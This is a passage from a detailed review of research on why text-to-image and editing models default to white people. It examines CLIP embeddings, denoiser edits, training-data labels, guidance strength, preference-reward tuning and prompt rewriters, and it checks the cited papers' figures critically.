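Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, came closer to a paired test, but changed the scene rather than the light. They chose 84 FairFace portraits, one for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups. Three open image editors applied 20 instructions to each portrait, such as showing the person as a chief executive, a cleaner or a wheelchair user. None of the instructions was to change the person's race or skin tone. Two vision-language models compared each of the 5,040 results with the original.

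| Race label of the original portrait | Edits that lightened the skin |
|---|---|
| Black or Indian | 72–75% |
| East Asian | 54% |
| White | 44% |

Changes in apparent race were much rarer, reaching 14% for Indian people and 1% for white people. So these editors often lightened skin without changing the person's apparent race, as we'd expect if lightening and perceived race are partly separate. The two shifts go together to some extent, since both affected Indian people more than white people.

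Human raters saw the same racial difference in lightening, but their scores showed only about a third as much lightening as those from the vision-language models. On a five-point scale where 3 means no change, the raters gave the three editors average scores of 3.18 to 3.22, while the models gave the same images 3.46 to 3.64. Some of what the models scored as lightening may have been a change in exposure that the raters ignored.

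Seo and colleagues also found that describing the person's appearance in the prompt reduced changes of race in one editor, FLUX.2-dev. This would suggest the editor could render the original person and only needed more guidance. But the reported figures are inconsistent. The reductions average 0.87 points across the seven groups, while the editor's average score without the descriptions was 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so it could fall by at most 0.62. Such descriptions may well reduce changes of race, but the size of the reported reduction is hard to trust.

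These are open editors working from a photograph, whereas Balestri tested closed products working from text. Lightening a Black woman's skin is evidence of how an editor tends to redraw people, but not of how often a generator would draw a Black woman when the user hasn't specified one.

### Repeated edits

When an image-editing model copies a picture repeatedly, with each output becoming the next input, small colour errors can accumulate and become visible. *FreqEdit* (2025) found that Nano Banana, the Google model in Balestri's test, kept its subjects consistent over ten rounds of editing but shifted the colours of the whole image. In *Banana100* (2026), Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues ran the later Nano Banana Pro for 100 rounds, mostly asking for an exact copy each time. Noise built up, and some images turned greenish. The researchers left out photorealistic human faces because distorted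 faces are disturbing to look at, so their 28,000 images can't show what happens to skin.

In a social media video that the Daily Dot described in 2025, someone repeatedly asked ChatGPT for an exact replica of a photograph of a white woman. Her skin gradually darkened and her hair changed texture, until the picture showed a Black woman who looked nothing like her. One repost of the video reached 9.1 million views.

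The drift was away from white, so a steady bias towards lighter skin can't explain it. A warm cast that grew with each copy might have darkened the skin until the model began to draw features it associated with darker-skinned people. If so, a rendering error would have changed the perceived race, which is the kind of link the lighting explanation depends on. But this is one video, chosen because it was surprising, and nobody appears to have measured how often such loops end this way or which way they usually drift.

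Even a large set of these loops would be hard to interpret. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) found that, with most editing methods, people looked less like the original as edits accumulated. After enough rounds, both the colour and the face have changed, so either could explain a new race label. A useful experiment would stop after the first copy, apply only its colour shift to the original face, and ask viewers and DeepFace to label both pictures.

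## Evidence from inside open models

Balestri located the default white pattern in the models' "representational space", but he could only count the faces that two closed products generated. Such counts can't show where a skew arises, because different internal causes can produce the same output.

An auditor who sees only a generator's images may be unable to tell whether its text encoder or its denoiser is responsible for a white default. One generator's encoder might give "person" nearly the same embedding as "white person", and its denoiser might accurately draw what that embedding specifies. Another's encoder might have no such bias, but its denoiser might have learned mostly from photographs of white people. Both could return 96 white faces in 100, and collecting a million more faces from each wouldn't distinguish the two causes.

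Anyone can download the weights (the numbers learned in training) of an open model such as Stable Diffusion. A researcher can then look up the embedding of "person" and measure its cosine similarity to other embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They can also change one component while keeping the others and the starting noise fixed, and see how the faces change.

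### CLIP and the word "person"

The oldest evidence of this kind is a 2022 test by Wolfe and Caliskan, in which CLIP ranked "a photo of a person" above every racial label far more often for white faces than for faces from five other groups. That comparison omits Middle Eastern faces. Elsewhere in the paper, the label without a race ranks first for less than 16.9% of faces in every non-white group, so Middle Eastern faces probably came closest to the white result.

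They also measured how similar CLIP's embeddings were within each group. The average similarity was 0.573 between two white faces and above 0.62 between two Indian, two East Asian or two Southeast Asian faces. They take this as a sign that race affects the embeddings of white faces less than those of the other three groups.

The label test compares different labels for one face at a time, so it doesn't directly show that "person" is closer to white faces than to other faces. For example, "a photo of a person" might score 0.24 for both a white face and a Black face, while "a photo of a white person" scores 0.23 for the white face and "a photo of a Black person" scores 0.28 for the Black face. The plain label would then score higher than the racial label for the white face and lower for the Black face, although it fits both faces equally well. A generator that used an encoder with these scores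 might have no white default.

The CLIP versions also differ. Wolfe and Caliskan tested a small one, ViT-B/32, while Ghosh and Caliskan describe Stable Diffusion's text encoder as coming from a larger one, ViT-L/14. Balestri recounts more direct evidence about images from Wolfe and Caliskan, who found that generators steered by CLIP could lighten the skin of a Black person in a starting image when the prompt named a national identity.

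Ghosh and Caliskan compared Stable Diffusion 2.1 images and found that "a person" looked most similar to images of a person from the US (0.77) and Australia (0.74), and least similar to images of a person from Ethiopia (0.34) and Papua New Guinea (0.31). Their abstract gives 0.43 for Africa and 0.41 for Asia. A University of Washington summary (2023) swaps these two figures, and the paper's results section also gives 0.41 for Africa. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

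Ghosh and Caliskan used CLIP to compare finished images, so their scores can't separate the encoder's effect from the denoiser's. They acknowledge that the bias could come from CLIP's embeddings or from other components. Both results also may not apply to newer generators that use a different encoder, such as T5, which was trained only on text.

### Changing the text embedding

*LightFair* (2025) tested whether distances between embeddings predict the gender mix of generated images. For each of 80 occupations, it measured how similar the occupation's text embedding was to the average embedding of images of men and to that of images of women, then generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion. The larger the difference between the two similarities, the more lopsided the gender mix. The embedding for "CEO" was closer to the average for men, and the embedding for "nurse" was closer to the average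 for women.

For six occupations they also compared the gap before and after the denoiser had done its work:

text gap = | similarity("doctor", "male doctor") − similarity("doctor", "female doctor") |

The image gap uses the same formula, with the average embeddings of generated images in place of the text embeddings. It was larger than the text gap, so the team concludes that the denoiser amplifies a bias that the encoder introduces. This is plausible, but similarities between two texts and similarities between two sets of images may not cover the same range in CLIP, so the larger image gap could partly reflect a difference in scale.

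These two tests cover only gender. For race, the team reports only the effect of altering the encoder. They fine-tuned it until an occupation's embedding was about equally close to the average images of white, Black and Asian people, and left the denoiser unchanged. They switched to the altered encoder a quarter of the way through denoising, because the early steps mostly determine the layout and the later ones the face.

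| Skew score (0 means equal shares) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gender, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Race, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Race, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

The racial skew fell by two thirds in version 1.5, but by little more than a third in version 2.1. The text embedding therefore strongly influences the race of the people in the images. This doesn't show that the skew began there, since adding the word "Black" to a prompt also changes who appears without showing that the original prompt caused the skew.

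To make that case for race, the team would need to show that "doctor" started closer to images of white people than to images of Black or Asian people. Their fine-tuning procedure already calculates these distances, so reporting them for all 80 occupations would take little extra work.

### Editing the denoiser

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for representations of race in the denoiser. They studied its narrowest layer, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To separate these, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts the layer's activity into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For Stable Diffusion the list had 5,120 features, many of which matched something visible, such as short hair or a moustache.

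They then trained a simple classifier to predict a face's race from the layer's activity, and calculated how much each feature contributed to the prediction. During generation they multiplied the most influential features. The features for Black people needed a factor of 5, while 1.5 was enough for Asian and Indian people. For each batch of images they picked one of the four groups at random, and left the features unchanged when they picked white.

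In *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026) edited both the text encoder and the denoiser. For each component, they built a graph of related concepts, such as "nurse", "male nurse" and "female nurse". Link strength in the text encoder's graph is the similarity between two concepts' embeddings. Link strength in the denoiser's graph is the extent to which two concepts depend on the same weights in the layers that connect text to image. They trained the encoder until the plain concept was equally close to each named version, then did the same to the denoiser.

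Both teams report race as a distance from equal shares among white, Black, Asian and Indian people:

skew = √( sum over the four groups of (share − ¼)² )

The score sets upper and lower limits on the largest group's share, but it doesn't identify that group. For a given score, the largest share is highest when the other three groups are equal, and lowest when the remaining people are concentrated in as few groups as possible. For example, a score of 0.558 fits both a split of 73%, 9%, 9% and 9% and a split of 68%, 32%, 0% and 0%.

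| Model and edit | Skew before | Skew after | Largest group before | Largest group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2, denoiser features | 0.718 | 0.447 | 86–87% | 47–64% |
| Stable Diffusion, denoiser features | 0.558 | 0.401 | 68–73% | 45–60% |
| Stable Diffusion, encoder and denoiser | 0.558 | 0.043 | 68–73% | 26–29% |

The shares in the last two columns are calculated from the formula and are approximate, because the Stable Diffusion scores are averages over four occupations. The largest group before editing was presumably white, but the scores alone can't confirm this. The two starting scores for Stable Diffusion are identical to three decimals, as are the scores for image quality, so they probably come from a single measurement.

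Of these models, P2 provides the best evidence about the cause. It has no text encoder and generates faces without a prompt, yet about 86% of its faces belonged to a single group. A denoiser can therefore learn a strong racial default from pictures alone. P2 was trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs, so its default may simply match unusually white training data.

The same edits worked much better for gender than for race. Shi and colleagues reduced the gender skew from 0.564 to 0.046 in Stable Diffusion and from 0.226 to 0.002 in P2. They say some racial features are still difficult to identify precisely. Race may involve more features than gender, or it may depend more on layers they didn't edit.

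Mansi and colleagues' comparison with older methods makes it harder to attribute the skew to one component. One method, which shifts the denoiser's activity in a learned direction, reduced Stable Diffusion's racial skew to 0.175, which puts the largest group at 40% or less. Another, which they describe as fine-tuning the text encoder, reduced it to 0.198, or 42% at most. Changing either the denoiser or the text encoder alone can apparently offset most of the skew, so an edit that works may be compensating for a bias that arose elsewhere.

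Mansi and colleagues argue that the encoder and denoiser need correcting together because the denoiser was trained with the encoder's original, skewed embeddings. When they changed only the encoder, the denoiser often produced images that showed neither the requested occupation nor anything else recognisable. Editing the denoiser as well restored the images. This is good evidence that the two components depend on each other, but weaker evidence of how much each contributes to the racial skew, since the team illustrates the problem mainly with the gender of nurses.

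### Whether compression enforces a default look

Smith and colleagues write in their survey that image compression can lose some skin tones and facial features. They go further and describe this loss as "enforcing a homogenized 'default' appearance regardless of the prompt", but they cite no measurement for this.

The editing results count against the strong form of the claim, that the compression stage forces every face towards a white default. Mansi and colleagues changed the encoder and denoiser but left the compression stage unchanged, and still brought the four racial groups close to equal shares, as measured by the FairFace classifier. The same kind of decoder also produced Ghosh and Caliskan's images of dark-skinned people from Papua New Guinea.

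Compression may still lighten very dark skin slightly or smooth away some features without changing the race that a classifier assigns. None of these experiments would detect that. A researcher could test for it without generating any images, by compressing and decoding photographs of real people with a wide range of skin tones and comparing the colours and features with the originals. If dark skin consistently came back lighter, compression would help to explain the skin colour results, but not the shortage of Black people.

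### Race in the training data

Until recently, researchers could only guess at the racial mix of the huge image collections used to train open models. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled all the people they could detect in one such collection, which contains about 400 million pictures from the web, each with its accompanying text. Software found 200 million people large enough to label, in 108 million of the pictures.

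Unlike the race classifiers in most audits of generators, the labelling software had an "unclear" option, which it applied to more than half of the people. It labelled about 28% white, roughly four times as many as it labelled Black, the next largest group. At least 56% of those who received a racial label were therefore labelled white. The white share rose further when the team accepted only confident labels.

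On 648 pictures, the software's labels agreed with the human annotators' labels about as well as the two annotators' labels agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa was 0.638 and 0.654, respectively). As in other studies, disagreements were most common over who looked white, Latino or Middle Eastern.

PHASE, an earlier image dataset with demographic labels, shows a similar pattern. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) evaluated CLIP on a PHASE validation set of 4,614 images, which includes 2,231 white samples, equal to about 48% of the number of images.

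These proportions are well below the white shares in much of the generators' output. Stable Diffusion XL returned 89% white people for prompts about "a human" in the 2024 count, and Stable Diffusion's largest group for the four occupations was around 70%. The gap suggests exaggeration but doesn't establish it, because Stable Diffusion learned from subsets of the larger LAION-5B, not from LAION-400M. Its developers also trained it further on images that scored well on an aesthetics model, which works much like a reward model and may have favoured some groups. The relevant comparison is also with people whose captions say "person" or "human" without mentioning race, who may be a whiter group than the people in the data as a whole.

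Girrbach and colleagues directly compared gender leanings in training data and model output. They took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and calculated how often each word appeared with pictures of women in the data. They then measured the gender leaning of the same words in CLIP and in two early versions of Stable Diffusion, for which they generated 742,000 images. A straight-line fit from the data explained 63% to 64% of the variation in Stable Diffusion's gender leanings. The result for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

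Even for gender, this figure only describes how well the data predicts which words lean towards women and which towards men. It doesn't measure exaggeration. If a model turned every 60–40 split in its data into 70–30, and every 70–30 split into 90–10, it would double every imbalance, yet the data would predict its output perfectly. The figure also doesn't mean that the data causes about 64% of the bias.

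There is less evidence that models exaggerate racial imbalances in particular. Shi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Perera and Patel, which found that face generators that take no prompts produced larger imbalances of gender, race and age than those in their training data. P2 is a generator of that type, but we don't know the racial mix of the celebrity photographs it was trained on, so we can't tell whether it did the same.

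Girrbach and colleagues also found that topics linked to white people included health, ageing, pregnancy and flowers, while those linked to other groups were often regional, such as Bollywood, Chinese culture and Islam. They see this as confirmation that white people are the default in the collection, which fits the idea of markedness. But part of the contrast may come from their method. They trained the racial labelling software on pictures found by searching captions for countries and related terms, so it may recognise non-white people more readily in settings that suggest a region. They acknowledge that the training relied on these regional ties.

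Their labels allow a more direct test. Researchers could select every picture whose original caption contains "person" and no racial or national term, then count the racial labels. If about 60% were white, the data alone would not explain Stable Diffusion's default, but if 90% were, the model might just be reproducing the proportions in its training data.

### How guidance can enlarge a small difference

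One way for a moderate majority in the data to become an overwhelming one in the output is guidance. In the mathematics of diffusion, the difference between the prompted and the empty prediction points towards images that fit the prompt better. Multiplying it by the guidance strength *w* has roughly the effect of raising the fit to the power *w*:

share of a type of image ∝ (its share without a prompt) × (its fit to the prompt)^*w*

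"Fit" here means how probable the prompt would be as a description of the image. Suppose a model with no prompt draws 60 white people for every 40 others, and images of white people fit "person" 1.3 times better. At a strength of 1, the ratio of white people to others is 78 to 40 (60 × 1.3 to 40), so 66% are white. At a strength of 7.5, which Mansi and colleagues used in some of their tests, the factor of 1.3 becomes 1.3^7.5, or about 7.15. The ratio is then 429 to 40, so 91% are white.

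| How much better white images fit "person" | *w* = 1 | *w* = 3 | *w* = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1.1 times | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| 1.3 times | 66% | 77% | 91% |
| 1.5 times | 69% | 84% | 97% |

The top row shows that guidance doesn't create a preference for white people in this example. Guidance changes the proportions only when images of one group fit "person" better than images of another, and it would reduce the white majority if images of people who aren't white fitted better.

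Such a difference could come from captions that name race only for people who aren't white. In the earlier example, captions named the race of half of those people, so the captions that didn't mention race described a group that was 75% white. A guidance strength of 7.5 would raise that share to 99.6%. If captions named race only as often as the human caption writers in the 2021 paper did, the white share would reach only 61%. Guidance therefore makes uneven captions a much more plausible explanation, but only if text on the web names race far more often than those caption writers did.

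Real guidance only approximates this calculation. The program applies the push at every step, while the image is still partly noise, and the accumulated result isn't exactly the distribution the formula describes. People also don't fall into two groups within which everyone fits a prompt equally well. Strong guidance favours the most typical images within each group as well as the group that fits best.

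A generator can have a strong default without prompt guidance. P2 takes no prompt, so it has no prompt guidance, yet its largest group made up about 86% of its faces. Guidance may still strengthen the default in Stable Diffusion. Anyone with a copy of that model could measure the effect by generating "a person" several hundred times at guidance strengths of 1, 3 and 7.5, with the same seeds at each strength, and comparing the racial mix.

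### In what sense the default is structural

Stable Diffusion 1.5 can produce images of people who aren't white, so its default is not "structural" in the strongest sense, that the model can't produce anything else. Mansi and colleagues reached near-equal shares by moving the model's representation of each occupation closer to its representations of people from named groups, which must already have been usable. The edit took about five minutes for the text encoder and three hours for the denoiser on a single graphics processor.

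The claim that the model's internal representations encode the skew has much better support. Changing the model's weights without rewording the prompt shifted the racial mix a lot in version 1.5 and less in version 2.1. Mansi and colleagues call such biases "structural properties of the model's learned concept associations", which is fair as long as "structural" doesn't imply permanent. But the edits were tested on occupations, and there are still no distance measurements to show how the encoder represents race for a plain "person".

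None of this shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash Image or GPT Image 1.5 represents people. Balestri may be right about them, but a hidden prompt rewriter that added "white" to most requests would have given him the same counts. Even within one family of open models, results from one version may not hold for another. Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed too few white people in Mucher and colleagues' census comparison, so whatever produced the default in version 1.5 had changed, or something else now outweighed it. Google and OpenAI could run the same distance measurements and edits on their own models, but outside researchers can't without the weights.

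## Reward models and sampling methods that narrow or widen the output

After training a generator on pictures and captions, many developers tune it towards images that people say they like. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) checked whether the 18 models on a leaderboard of open image generators had been tuned this way. Ten had, three had not, and the documentation for the other five didn't include this information.

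The tuning usually relies on a reward model, which scores an image given its prompt. If the reward model gives white faces higher scores, tuning could create the default white pattern or strengthen an existing one.

### What the scores come from and where developers use them

Most reward models are trained on people's choices between generated images. PickScore's training data came from users of a web app, who typed a prompt and picked the image they preferred. For ImageReward, annotators rated images on fidelity, harmlessness and fit to the prompt, then ranked them. For HPS (Human Preference Score), annotators ranked images from ten generators. Some developers also use CLIP's scores as a reward, although CLIP wasn't trained on preferences.

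Developers can use a reward model's scores to remove images from the training data or to adjust the generator's weights. They can also leave the generator unchanged, produce several images for each request and show the user only the highest-scoring one.

Choosing among candidate images can change the racial mix a lot. Suppose a generator draws white people 60% of the time and the product keeps the highest-scoring of four images. If scores don't depend on race, 60% of the people users see are white. If scores follow a bell curve and white faces score half a standard deviation higher on average, the share rises to about 72%. If white faces always score higher than any others, it rises to 97%, because users see a person who isn't white only when none of the four candidates shows a white person.

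### Raising the score by changing the noise

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether pushing an image towards a higher score changes the race of the person in it. They needed starting images of people from several racial groups, made from prompts that don't mention race. Getting these by chance would have taken too long, so they searched for starting noise that produced them.

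The experiment covered 15 occupations, four racial groups and two genders. For each combination, the researchers made three reference pictures with another generator, FLUX.1-dev, using prompts such as "a photo of an Asian female doctor". They then adjusted random noise to make the output resemble the references, first for 200 rounds with a prompt that named the gender and occupation, then for another 200 with a prompt that named only the occupation. When this worked, "a photo of a doctor" produced, for example, an Asian woman. It didn't always work, so the groups were unequal in size.

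From there they used a method called ReNO, which keeps the generator and the prompt fixed and looks for the noise whose image scores highest:

best noise = the ε that maximises *R*(*G*(ε, *p*), *p*)

Here ε is the noise, *p* the prompt, *G* the generator and *R* the reward model. The program gets there in small steps:

new ε = ε + η × gradient of [*K*(ε) + λ × *R*(*G*(ε, *p*), *p*)]

The gradient is the direction in which the bracketed quantity rises fastest, and η is the step size. *K* penalises unusual noise, and λ sets the weight of the reward. A negative λ makes the program lower the score instead of raising it. Each image went through 100 steps.

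The three generators were SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a fast version of PixArt-α, which each generate an image in one step. The rewards included PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and an aesthetics predictor. As a control, the team used "Incompression", a formula with no learned preferences that is based only on the amount of fine detail in the image.

To label race, they compared each image's CLIP embedding with average embeddings of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race. The labels were Asian, Black, Latino and white.

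| Reward | Images of non-white people that became white | Ranking of matched faces |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% | White highest, Asian lowest |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | White highest, Asian lowest |
| CLIP | 36.2% | Black generally lowest |

With HPS and ImageReward, more than 80% of the images of Black people ended up labelled "white", while images of white people nearly always stayed white. More than 39% of the images of women became images of men with ImageReward, and more than 26% did with CLIP.

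Part of this drift might have happened with any reward. The search had found rare noise that made a generator depart from its default, and almost any disturbance could return it to that default. The control should show how much of the drift comes from disturbance alone, but the written results don't include its effect on race. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the control rewards fine detail, as in the main text, or penalises it, as in the supplement's formula.

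The runs with a negative λ provide a better check. They also disturbed the noise, but the people in the images mostly kept their racial label, and with HPS and ImageReward some who weren't Black became Black. So the sign of λ matters, which is hard to explain if the generators were just returning to their default.

The labels are a weaker point because CLIP supplied them and HPS is a tuned version of CLIP. Raising an image's HPS score could therefore have moved its embedding towards the white portraits by more than its visible appearance changed. The published examples do show visible changes of race, but the team reports no human check of the labels.

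In a separate test with prompts that named the person's gender, PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

### Scores for matched faces

To find out why the images drifted, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of pictures that differ mainly in the person's race and gender. The pictures came from three existing collections, one of faces and two of people at work or in other settings. They paired every picture in a set with the same text.

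HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest on average, with white men above white women. They did so even when the text described "a dishonest person", so the ranking doesn't simply reflect an association between white faces and praise. VQAScore, a reward model that uses another model to check whether the picture shows what the text describes, ranked white people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones.

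A consistent order of scores would explain why repeated small steps towards a higher score end at a white face. But ranks don't show how large the differences are, and the paper reports that their size varied. A tiny difference could be enough to produce a white face after 100 steps towards a higher score, yet hardly matter to a developer who uses the score once to discard blurry pictures. The pictures in a set also differ in small ways besides race, such as earrings or facial hair.

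### Attractive faces and pale skin

Mannering and colleagues suggest another way human preferences could change generated faces. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four portraits, telling them that all were AI-generated, although half were photographs. Participants tended to give higher ranks to the photographs of people they found attractive, even when the instructions asked only about image quality.

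The team then edited 100 portraits, changing one of 40 facial attributes at a time, and scored the 16,000 results. "Attractive" had the strongest correlation with the score for four of the five preference models, reaching 0.68 for HPSv2.1. "Pale skin" was one of the 40 attributes but wasn't among the five strongest correlates for any reward model, so these edits are not evidence that the models reward pale skin. For the aesthetics predictor, blond hair had the strongest correlation, at 0.37. This result is slightly more relevant to race, because Stable Diffusion's developers used an aesthetics model to select training pictures.

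PixArt-α generated 100 faces for each of three prompts ("a photo of a face", and the same with "attractive" or "unattractive"). A classifier labelled all 300 white both before and after noise optimisation with HPSv2.1. This is a striking white default, but it meant the test could not show whether optimisation changes the race of non-white faces, because there were none to begin with.

Their fine-tuning experiment is more informative because it changed the generator's weights, as developers do when they tune a product. The team tuned a small face generator with PickScore and compared 1,000 images from the same seeds before and after tuning. Faces became younger and more feminine, and non-white faces often became white. The team writes in the supplement that preference tuning also shifts faces towards lighter skin, but it measured race labels, not skin colour.

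### Video generators before and after tuning

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared video generators before and after preference tuning. They wrote 42 prompts about everyday activities, such as a person baking cookies, and generated ten videos for each. Three vision-language models labelled the main character with one of seven ethnic groups.

The paper reports each group's share minus an equal share, which it gives as one seventh. But one score is −0.43, and with seven groups no score could fall below −0.14. The published scores add up only if the equal share depends on how many groups appeared in the videos. On that basis, the white shares are:

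| Video generator | Reward model used for tuning | White before | White after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | HPSv2.0 | 97% | 98% |
| VideoCrafter2 | HPSv2.1 and two video models | 89% | 89% |
| VCM-VC2 | HPSv2.0 | 89% | 87% |
| VCM-VC2 | HPSv2.1 | 89% | 93% |
| VCM-VC2 | PickScore | 89% | 88% |

The paper describes large falls in white overrepresentation after tuning with HPS, but these come from the changing baseline, and the white share hardly moved. Each figure is based on 420 videos, so even the rise from 89% to 93% could just about be due to chance. However, the rarest groups, Black and East Asian people, appeared in about a dozen of VCM-VC2's videos before tuning and in none after tuning with either version of HPS.

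These generators had a strong white default before any preference tuning, so tuning can't have created it. Their white share had little room to rise, though, so tuning might still create a white default in a generator that starts with a more even mix.

Cai and colleagues showed that tuning can greatly change the gender mix of a model's output. They trained one reward model to score men higher and another to score women higher, and tuned VCM-VC2 with each. The first raised men's share of the people in its videos from about 90% to 98%, and the second lowered it to 65%. A similar experiment on race would show how far tuning could reduce the white default.

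Their reward model results partly conflict with Abdel Magid and colleagues', because both versions of HPS gave white people slightly lower scores than an even split would imply when scoring images of seven ethnic groups against prompts that said only "a person". The images came from separate prompts and weren't matched, so differences in composition or quality may have affected the scores. Abdel Magid and colleagues' matched sets control for this better, but given the disagreement, HPS may not favour white people in every kind of picture.

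Cai and colleagues also report that white people made up 43% of the preferences in HPS's training data and 40% in PickScore's. They call this a strong preference for white people, but that conclusion depends on what share of the people in the images shown to raters were white. If that share was also 43% for HPS, its raters did not favour white people overall.

### How far this applies to commercial products

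Noise optimisation differs greatly from the tuning used for commercial generators. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and optimises each image separately for one score, whereas tuning changes the weights and affects every later image. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test other ways of using rewards, and that one-step models may have their own biases. A company may also combine several rewards, or penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

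The experiments therefore make it plausible that preference tuning contributes to the white default in Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5, but they can't show how much. Comparing either model before and after tuning would measure the effect in that model.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Tuning reduces variety in language models too, an effect researchers call mode collapse. A tuned model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke each time. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces mode collapse partly to "typicality bias", people's tendency to prefer familiar text.

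To test for this bias, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and checked which one the raters had found more helpful. The raters favoured the answer that an untuned language model considered more probable. *Verbalized Sampling* then derives what tuning on such ratings would do:

tuned probability ∝ (original probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α / β

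Here α is the strength of the typicality bias, and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Any positive α raises γ above 1, which makes common answers more common. For example, if a model chooses between two equally good answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, a γ of 3 changes those probabilities to 77% and 23%.

This formula can't be applied directly to a generator that draws 60% white people, because it works on individual answers rather than groups. If every face were equally probable and white faces were just more numerous, this kind of tuning would leave the white share at 60%. The share would rise only if the most typical images were disproportionately of white people. Another limitation is that the evidence for the bias comes from text, though people may well have similar tastes in pictures.

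Verbalized sampling is meant to recover the lost variety without retraining. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues argue that a tuned model asked for one joke gives its most typical joke, but when it is asked for a distribution of jokes, its most typical response is a varied set. In creative writing, the method's output was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as the output from direct requests.

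*Verbalized Sampling* exploits a gap between what a model can describe and what it does. A later paper, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), tests ways to close that gap. One of its prompts tells a model that it returned the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs and asks it to match a target distribution instead.

Much of the method's benefit may come from asking for several answers at once rather than from asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the version with probabilities covered 87.2%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

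### Two readings of Sood's result

In Sood's Harvard College thesis, an adapted form of verbalized sampling, a prompting method, produced more varied people. According to Sood, this indicates that the model has access to a more varied underlying distribution. She also argues that the bias looks too strong to come from the training data alone, although she had no access to that data.

If she means the image model, it would have to produce varied people for "a human" under some conditions, and tuning or the usual sampling method would have to hide most of that variety. But the chat model in front of it could also have written several different descriptions, such as a young Korean man and an elderly Nigerian woman, and passed each one to the image model to draw. This would show that the image model can draw people of many races on request, but not that it would ever draw them for "a human".

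The second reading seems more likely. An image generator like Stable Diffusion can't act on a request for five answers with probabilities. Something has to interpret the instruction and produce separate answers, and in ChatGPT and Gemini a language model can do that. The two readings overlap if one network both writes the text and draws the picture, since what it learned about human variety might then affect both tasks.

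For open models, Abdel Magid and colleagues provide better evidence of hidden variety. They searched for starting noise and found some that produced images of people of several races from a prompt naming only an occupation, with no language model rewriting the prompt. But the search often failed when it began directly with that prompt, so they first used one that also named the gender. Such noise may be so rare that an ordinary user would almost never draw it.

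Saving the text that reaches the image model would largely settle whether the language model's words produce the variety in images from Sood's products. If the text names races or nationalities, a researcher could delete those words, leave everything else unchanged and generate the images again. If nearly everyone then came out white, the deleted words had produced the variety.

A varied set of descriptions can still misrepresent the model's own distribution. Suppose the chat model lists a white man with a probability of 60% and four people of other races with 10% each. Drawing each person once gives a set that is 20% white, although it should be 60% white according to the stated probabilities.

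## Prompt rewriting, developers' corrections and the choice of baseline

If a chat model turns "a doctor" into "a Nigerian doctor in her fifties" before sending the prompt to the image model, the image model will probably draw a Black woman, whatever it would have drawn for the original prompt. A company can therefore change the default that users see by changing the chat model's instructions, without retraining the image model.

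How far the default moves depends on how often the rewriter names a race and which races it names:

white share = *r* × *q* + (1 − *r*) × *d*

Here *r* is the share of requests in which the rewriter names a race, *q* is the share of those in which the named race is white, and *d* is the white share of the image model's output when the prompt names no race. The formula assumes that the image model always follows the prompt. If *d* is 96% and *q* is 20%, a rewriter that names a race in half of all requests lowers the white share to 58%. One that names a race in a tenth of requests lowers it only to 88%.

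### What rewriters add to a prompt

Baumann and nine co-authors, led by Aleksandra Urman, studied the text that prompt rewriters produce. They wrote 280 short English prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room". They made 31 more versions of each prompt by adding a place and translating the result into a language spoken there, with a different combination of place and language each time. Including the originals, this gave 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. The team sent the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026, and saved the rewritten versions.

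To measure how much a place changed the rewriting, they compared embeddings of the rewritten texts:

markedness = 1 − similarity(rewritten plain prompt, rewritten prompt with a place)

The US had the lowest score in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, and the UK had the next lowest. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47 in DALL-E 3. The plain prompts were in English, which may have lowered the scores for the US and UK. But Germany had the third-lowest score, below Australia and India, whose prompts were in English, so language can't fully explain the ranking. When a user doesn't name a country, these rewriters seem to produce prompts close to those they would write for the US.

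For other places, they often added clichés, such as pyramids for Egypt, and snow and birch trees for Finland even in prompts about advertising or politics. DALL-E 3's rewriter added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to the prompt "an opposition politician in Australia".

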